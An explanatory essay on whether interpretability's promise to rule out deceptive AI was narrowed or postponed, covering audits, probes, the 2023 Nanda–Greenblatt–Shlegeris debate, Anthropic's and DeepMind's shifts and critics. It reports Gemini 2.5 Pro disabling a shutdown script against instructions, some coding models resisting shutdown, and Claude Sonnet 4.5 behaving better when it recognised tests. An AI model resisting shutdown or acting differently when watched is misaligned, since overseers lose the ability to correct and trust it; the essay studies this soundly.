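The advocates' 2022 plan required claims that hold for every possible input, and none of these results is such a claim. DeepMind's probe came closest to perfection, but it detects only one property of a prompt, and the team tested it on only two jailbreaks that were absent from its training data. The findings in the system cards cover only the situations that researchers examined.

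An audit that finds nothing is also weak evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is an even chance that a model has a hidden objective, and uses a method that would find one 13% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden objective falls only to

0.87 / (0.87 + 1) ≈ 47%.

Sampling makes a failure to find suspicion even less informative. To measure how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript. If the model represented its suspicion at 1% of the tokens, they would miss it in 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, of transcripts. Something like this seems to have happened in the blackmail test, where the NLA detected less suspicion than the model openly expressed. Reading every token would solve this, but only for the transcripts people chose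 to read.

A claim about how a model behaves on every input includes inputs it has not received, and activations may reveal little about what it would do with those. Bazzani and Mossing report that a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues tested if several tools for reading activations, including NLAs, could predict whether changing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The tools did no better than a method that used only the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing had similar trouble telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Their improvements to NLAs did not help, and they suggested that the information might not be in the activations.

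An activation vector records the model's response to one input, but the model's responses to other inputs depend on its weights. This is why the advocates had planned to trace circuits through the weights, and a better description of activations, in features or in English, cannot replace that step. NLAs could also miss a danger that older methods would catch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a secret trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, even when mechanistic methods can detect it.

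## Were the safety claims narrowed or postponed?

By 2025 researchers could use interpretability to find specific problems in individual models, but nobody had used it to show that a model would never deceive anyone. People who had hoped for that guarantee could either narrow their safety claims or postpone them.

Narrowing a claim means promising less than before. For example, "interpretability will show that this model never deceives anyone" might become "interpretability will catch many deceptive models". Postponing a claim means keeping the promise but adding a condition, such as "once we can find the model's rarest features" or a later date. People can do both at once. Losing confidence in a claim is neither narrowing nor postponing it, since someone can think a guarantee unlikely and still work towards it.

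In 2021 Olah ranked several hopes for interpretability, from complete confidence in a system down to a rough sense of how risky the next one might be. Since the modest hopes are as old as the ambitious ones, a modest statement from 2025 is a sign that the safety claims were narrowed only if its author has also given up the larger hope.

The main later statements come from people at three companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025, and Anthropic made more specific commitments in its Frontier Safety Roadmap in 2026. Nanda, who by then led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gave a long interview to the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025. That December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out the team's new approach, and an OpenAI researcher who had worked on the weight-sparse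 models, writing in a personal capacity, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

| Date | Author | Promise | Condition | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2019 | Olah, as reported by Hubinger | Developers can find a dangerous goal before release and train another model | The AI is not trying to deceive the tools | Not stated |
| 2020 | Olah and colleagues, *Zoom In* | People can understand features and circuits; nothing about safety | Researchers can deal with polysemantic neurons | "Speculative" |
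| Mar 2022 | Nanda | Inspecting random parts of a model may reveal deception | Those parts are interpretable | One of 19 hopes, with quick scores |
| Sept 2022 | Elhage and colleagues | A model will never deliberately deceive anyone | A complete list of features, with their circuits traced | The most promising tool, but very difficult |
| May 2023 | Olah | The same | Superposition solved | "A significant chance of not working" |
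| Dec 2023 | Nanda, in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* | Understanding the gist of a mechanism can be useful | None for modest uses; about 99.9% explained to rule out deception | Pessimistic about ruling it out |
| Apr 2025 | Amodei | A check-up that is very likely to find a wide range of problems | Five to ten more years of progress | Would "bet strongly" on it |
| July 2025 | Nanda, to Wiblin | Fairly reliable detection of deception | Other safeguards cover the gaps | High chance of a medium benefit |
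| Dec 2025 | Google DeepMind | Progress on particular safety problems | Methods succeed on measurable tasks | Already more promising than the old approach |
| Dec 2025 | *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* | Full understanding of neural networks | Better measures and methods, starting with small models | "Might not even be possible" |
| Oct 2026 | Anthropic | Evidence for a wider assessment of a model's alignment | Used with other methods | Already "an important part" of assessments |

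The safety goal was most ambitious in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues wanted a claim that covered every possible input. Most statements from 2025 and 2026 are closer to the 2019 version, in which interpretability would give developers a second chance.

### The December 2023 debate

Two months after Anthropic announced that the next obstacle was engineering, Nanda discussed the field's prospects with Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, which Oliver Habryka moderated. Nanda suggested that if current models looked like a mess, superposition might be the reason, and that much better sparse autoencoders might make things clearer.

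Shlegeris called this coherent but said it needed "a totally different justification". If researchers had already explained models well, their results would be a reason to expect more success, but if they blamed superposition for poor results, they had to argue that it was the cause and that someone could remove it. Any postponed claim has this weakness, because each new condition makes it depend less on results and more on a theory about why the results are poor.

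Nanda's best result concerned an attention head in GPT-2 that makes the model less likely to repeat certain words. When researchers restricted the head to that job, it kept 77% of its effect on the model's loss, or 30% to 40% under a more specific account of how it works. Nanda also cited a neuron that responds to French text as a sign that networks have some real structure. Shlegeris replied that it might be doing "something inexplicable, but only in cases where the text is in French". Greenblatt added that a model with several such neurons presumably uses each for something more specific, so much of a neuron's value could lie in what the label "French" leaves out. Nanda agreed that there was a lot of underlying complexity.

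Greenblatt doubted that even a complete explanation of a model would rule out deceptive alignment. If researchers turned the model into a huge program in which every variable had a clear meaning and every step made sense by itself, the steps might still interact in ways that amounted to scheming, unless the program was also very cleanly organised, which Greenblatt thought very unlikely. Even if the research went well, Greenblatt did not expect its evidence to shift the odds against deceptive alignment by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold shift would be valuable evidence, but it would still leave someone who started at even odds with about a 9% chance that the model was deceptive.

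Measuring how well the tools worked would also be hard. Researchers can train a model to be deceptive and see if the tools catch it, but Shlegeris thought such tests would be either too easy or too hard. If researchers used only simple training methods, the deception might be easier to find than deception that arose naturally. If they could use any method, they could train the model to evade tools that would have caught a naturally deceptive one.

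Greenblatt was more hopeful about proving that a model is deceptive than about proving that it isn't. Interpretability might help people find an input that leads a model to try to take over, and one clear example would be enough to prove deception. Habryka suggested asking a model an innocent question and watching for features related to murder and deception. Greenblatt thought a probe would do this better, and DeepMind's later experiments with harmful requests suggested the same.

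In the comments, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed a goal between partial and full understanding. Researchers could look for a small set of variables that almost completely determines what some part of a network does. They could then rule out other influences on that part without explaining how it works. Shah replied that the field was already trying to do this, but small sets did not determine even one narrow piece of behaviour precisely enough.

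### Anthropic's check-up

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei treated superposition mainly as a past obstacle that had "blocked progress for a while" until researchers found that sparse autoencoders could extract clearer concepts. He acknowledged that the 30 million features Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet were a small fraction of the total, since even a small model might contain a billion concepts, but he was mainly worried about running out of time.

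Amodei wanted a "brain scan" for AI models that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. Developers would use it as doctors use an MRI scan, to diagnose a problem, treat it and scan again. Amodei expected interpretability to reach this point between 2030 and 2035, but thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

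This is both narrower and later than the 2022 plan. A scan that is very likely to find problems will sometimes miss one. If it caught 90% of deceptive models and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would cut the odds that a model was deceptive by a factor of ten, which is the most Greenblatt had expected from interpretability. Anthropic's goal for 2027 was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems", and a tool could meet that goal while missing the most dangerous one. Amodei also argued that progress was not all-or-nothing, because every advance makes it easier to diagnose models. That is true of a diagnostic tool but was much less true of the 2022 plan, because an incomplete list of features cannot rule anything out.

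Amodei asked what anyone would do with the features and circuits even if researchers knew all of them, and admitted that a gap remained between theory and practical value. The essay's main evidence that the gap could close was Anthropic's auditing game. Amodei still tentatively made one larger claim, that people who could look inside models might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

The added condition is partly political, so researchers cannot meet it themselves. Amodei wanted the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, so that democracies could gain a lead of one or two years and use some of it for interpretability before building the most powerful systems. He did not want governments to require "brain scans" of AI models yet, because nobody knew what such a law should require of companies.

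Anthropic's commitments for 2026 were more limited. In May its roadmap included a goal to carry out systematic "alignment assessments" of Claude by 1 October. Anthropic said the assessments would use interpretability findings, and that it would check its methods on models it had deliberately misaligned. On 19 October Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of the assessments and that all its recent system cards included evidence from it. The company had done less testing with misaligned models than it had intended. It then retired the goal "in its current form" while it considered which goals would do most for alignment.

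The goal also covered Claude's training data and the public document that sets out how Claude should behave, so this does not mean that interpretability had failed. Anthropic had largely done what it said it would do with interpretability, which was to contribute evidence to an assessment. That is a much smaller task than ruling out deception. None of the dated goals in the October roadmap concerns interpretability, so Amodei's target for 2027 is not among them. The roadmap also states that the company's assessments and monitoring are enough to argue that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its current models is "very low (though not negligible)", whereas the 2022 plan had aimed for something closer to certainty.

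The interpretability team's description of its work has changed less. According to an earlier copy of its web page, Anthropic wanted to explain models' behaviour "in detail" and use this to solve problems ranging from bias to autonomous harmful behaviour. In the version online in late November 2026, Anthropic wants to explain models' behaviour and identify problems that are hard to see from outside. According to this version, the team mapped mechanisms in its early work and now increasingly applies its methods to real models. These small changes in wording are weak evidence by themselves, but they are consistent with the move from guarantees to diagnosis.

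Amodei has therefore both narrowed and postponed the promise. The company's formal commitments are narrower still, but outsiders can check whether it has met them.

### Nanda's change of mind

Nanda's statements show the clearest narrowing by one person. In 2022 Nanda saw auditing for deception as a fallback, but by the end of 2023 was pessimistic about ruling deception out. Summarizing their July 2025 interview, Wiblin said that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field "is probably dead", and that Nanda had moved from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

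Nanda gave technical and practical reasons. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a forum post about the same interview, quotes Nanda as saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". Nanda thought models were too messy and saw no realistic way to understand enough of the mess to give robust guarantees. Nanda also expected competition to push companies to deploy very capable systems before researchers understood them well enough.

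Nanda also thought that researchers were too quick to trust an explanation that fitted their results. As an example, Nanda told Wiblin about a study from David Bau's research group, which altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change seemed thorough, because the model also gave train directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. But the researchers might have left the old fact in place and added a stronger one that overrode it. Later work found signs of this, as the altered model could answer "Rome" when a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born. This matters for safety because a developer might think a model has lost dangerous knowledge when it has only stopped using it, and someone else could bring that knowledge back.

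In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made the narrowing official by announcing that it had stopped pursuing the complete reverse engineering of networks. The team would now work directly on safety problems and judge its progress by "proxy tasks", measurable problems in current models that stand in for problems expected in future ones. Nanda (2025) gave the same reasons for the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether the team was giving up, then concedes that, strictly speaking, it was giving up on complete reverse engineering. The team felt no less hopeful about its real goal of making advanced AI safe.

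Google DeepMind still listed superposition, especially superposition that spreads features across layers, among the reasons near-complete understanding was far out of reach. Only eight months earlier, Amodei had described it as an obstacle that researchers had got past. The two were partly answering different questions. Sparse autoencoders had made it possible to find many features, which was enough for Amodei's purposes, but DeepMind's team pointed out that they still left a large reconstruction error that showed no sign of going away. Networks also sometimes compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes experiments hard to interpret. AI agents now work through many steps and use outside tools, so an explanation of one step covers less of what they do.

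### The case for partial understanding

The best argument for partial understanding is that no other safety method offers a guarantee either. Nanda told Wiblin that people should not expect certainty from any field of safety research, and that detecting deceptive AI with medium reliability would be "incredibly helpful". Nanda favours the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, in which several imperfect safeguards are combined so that each can catch failures the others miss.

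Suppose that behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and an interpretability tool misses 60%. If the tool's failures are unrelated to those of the tests, the two together miss only 12%. But if the tool fails on all the models that the tests miss, adding it catches no additional deceptive models. It is reasonable to expect some independence between their failures, since interpretability uses different evidence, but nobody has measured how much.

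Partial understanding has also helped with a real problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to behave well when it recognised a test. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests had fallen to 0%, but it rose to about 8% when researchers suppressed that recognition. They used a direction calculated from a single pair of prompts, and their understanding of what was happening inside the model was very incomplete. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that the direction might have contained concepts related to misbehaviour and so caused some of it, though DeepMind's team did not think this had happened.

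DeepMind's researchers think a network contains some clear structure, which determines the most important features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. They believe the field's successes came from studying the clear part and are willing to leave the rest unexplained. They also think very powerful AI could arrive within two to five years, so they especially value work that will be useful by then. If it does arrive that soon, a method that could provide a guarantee in 20 years would come too late.

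The team also regretted spending much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately without knowing how much accuracy any particular purpose required. It learned more from trying to use the autoencoders, as in its experiments on harmful requests.

### What partial understanding gives up

One of DeepMind's own examples also shows the weakness of this approach. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and warned it the computer would shut it down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the researchers asked it to allow the shutdown. They read its written reasoning and found it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it shutdown took priority, it always complied. (Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted.) The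 DeepMind investigation was quick and convincing, but nobody looked inside the model. Nanda told Wiblin that this was "slightly embarrassing for the fancy mech interp techniques".

If any method that works is acceptable, it is unclear what interpretability in particular offers. Google DeepMind agreed that its new programme was not really mechanistic interpretability and said that the name did not matter. Even if the name does not matter, the distinction does. Elhage and colleagues wanted to look inside models because tests cover only the inputs that people try. Researchers who check a probe or a steering vector on a set of examples rely on those examples in the same way, so they may have a better test than before, but they still lack what made interpretability different from testing.

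Judging every method by its immediate usefulness could also discourage work that takes longer to produce results. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how people would use their theories, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to succeed within ten years. DeepMind's team granted that undirected research might produce the largest breakthroughs and thought that part of the field should continue with it. It argued that too many researchers already preferred such work, but admitted that it found this hard to judge.

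*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues for keeping the original goal because someone who fixes a model without knowing why the fix works cannot predict when it will stop working, and future AI systems may be very different from current ones. The essay compares partial methods to finding a bug from messages a program prints as it runs, and full understanding to using a debugger, which shows everything the program is doing. A reader added that full understanding might be harder for a model to evade than partial methods, and would let people correct the cause of a problem.

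The essay also argues that progress in ambitious work can be measured. A 2022 study of how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to" found a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all. OpenAI's weight-sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although researchers had to train those models specially. But on the strictest tests that the writer and colleagues could think of, every existing interpretability technique scored zero.

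This claim has been postponed. The promise is still full understanding, but researchers would first have to produce a readable model as capable as GPT-1, which dates from 2018, and then use what they learned to attempt GPT-2. The interpretability company Goodfire also still makes a large promise. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, it says it wants to trace problems in models to their root causes and "make surgical edits to robustly fix them".

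Another reader of the OpenAI researcher's essay asked what it would mean to fully understand a model. It could mean that one person can answer any question about the model, but a large model contains more detail than anyone can hold in mind. It could instead mean that the person can answer any single question given enough time, but to be certain of the answer, they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model made it wrong. If the aim is only to give better answers than other methods, it is hard to see how it differs from DeepMind's. The objection is strong because it applies even if researchers solve superposition. The reader still wanted the ambitious research to continue, since its results seemed more likely to carry over to very different AI systems.

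### Whether the promises keep receding

Some people outside the field saw these changes as part of a longer pattern. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had criticised interpretability for years. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a response to Amodei's essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that one technique after another had caused excitement and then disappointment, and that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent".

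Their list begins with images that researchers generated to show what individual neurons respond to, then turns to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that seem to influence a classifier. Some of those maps hardly changed when researchers replaced parts of the trained network with random values, so they could not have shown what the network had learned. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that handled one task, but those parts did worse when the team slightly changed the task's format. The list ends with sparse autoencoders, which did poorly at detecting harmful requests.

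The list shows that researchers have often been too optimistic, but not that they kept making the same promise. Different groups invented these methods for different purposes, and few had offered to prove a model safe. The record of Olah and Anthropic is better evidence of a repeated promise. In 2021 Olah considered scale the main difficulty. In early 2023 it was superposition, and that October Anthropic said it was engineering. By July 2024 Olah had a list of five further hurdles, and in 2025 Amodei asked for five to ten more years. Solving one problem often reveals the next, and Anthropic did make progress on each. But when a promise gains a new condition every year or so, outsiders have little way to tell slow progress from failure.

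Hendrycks and Hiscott also argued that the goal itself was mistaken. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can keep in mind takes up about a kilobyte, roughly a billion times less. If a paragraph could capture what the model did, nobody would need so large a model. But advocates such as Olah had in mind a large, searchable database rather than a paragraph. The stronger part of the argument is that any summary leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This objection applies especially to DeepMind's willingness to leave the long tail of messy rules unexplained.

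They recommended studying patterns across many neurons at once, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules. Hendrycks had helped to develop one such approach, called representation engineering. Anthropic later used a method of this kind on Sonnet 4.5, based on a simple direction, which gave their advice some support. But such methods offer no more of a guarantee than the ones they criticised.

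Potts published a defence of the field three months later, arguing that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that networks should be easier to understand because people built them and can inspect every part. Researchers can also do experiments on a network that would be impossible on a brain. In one that Nanda described to Wiblin, researchers ask a model which sport Babe Ruth plays, but give one part of it the activations from a question about Michael Jordan. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part probably contains the knowledge. These advantages make an explanation easier to test, but they do not ensure that a short one exists, which was the question in dispute.

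Potts gave examples to counter the charge that interpretability had led to no improvements. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of inspecting image classifiers to build a better one, and the discovery of induction heads later helped researchers design alternatives to the transformer. Potts also counted informal studies of how networks behave, such as the work that led to better ways of representing word order. Including such studies makes it easier to show that interpretability has been useful, but most of them have little to do with reverse engineering.

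These examples are about making models better, and Potts had no success story for safety. Potts advised the field to work on deeper theory, study problems people care about, and "diversify away from AI safety". Someone could accept all of Potts's arguments for the research and still agree with Hendrycks and Hiscott that it had not delivered the safety benefits its advocates had promised.
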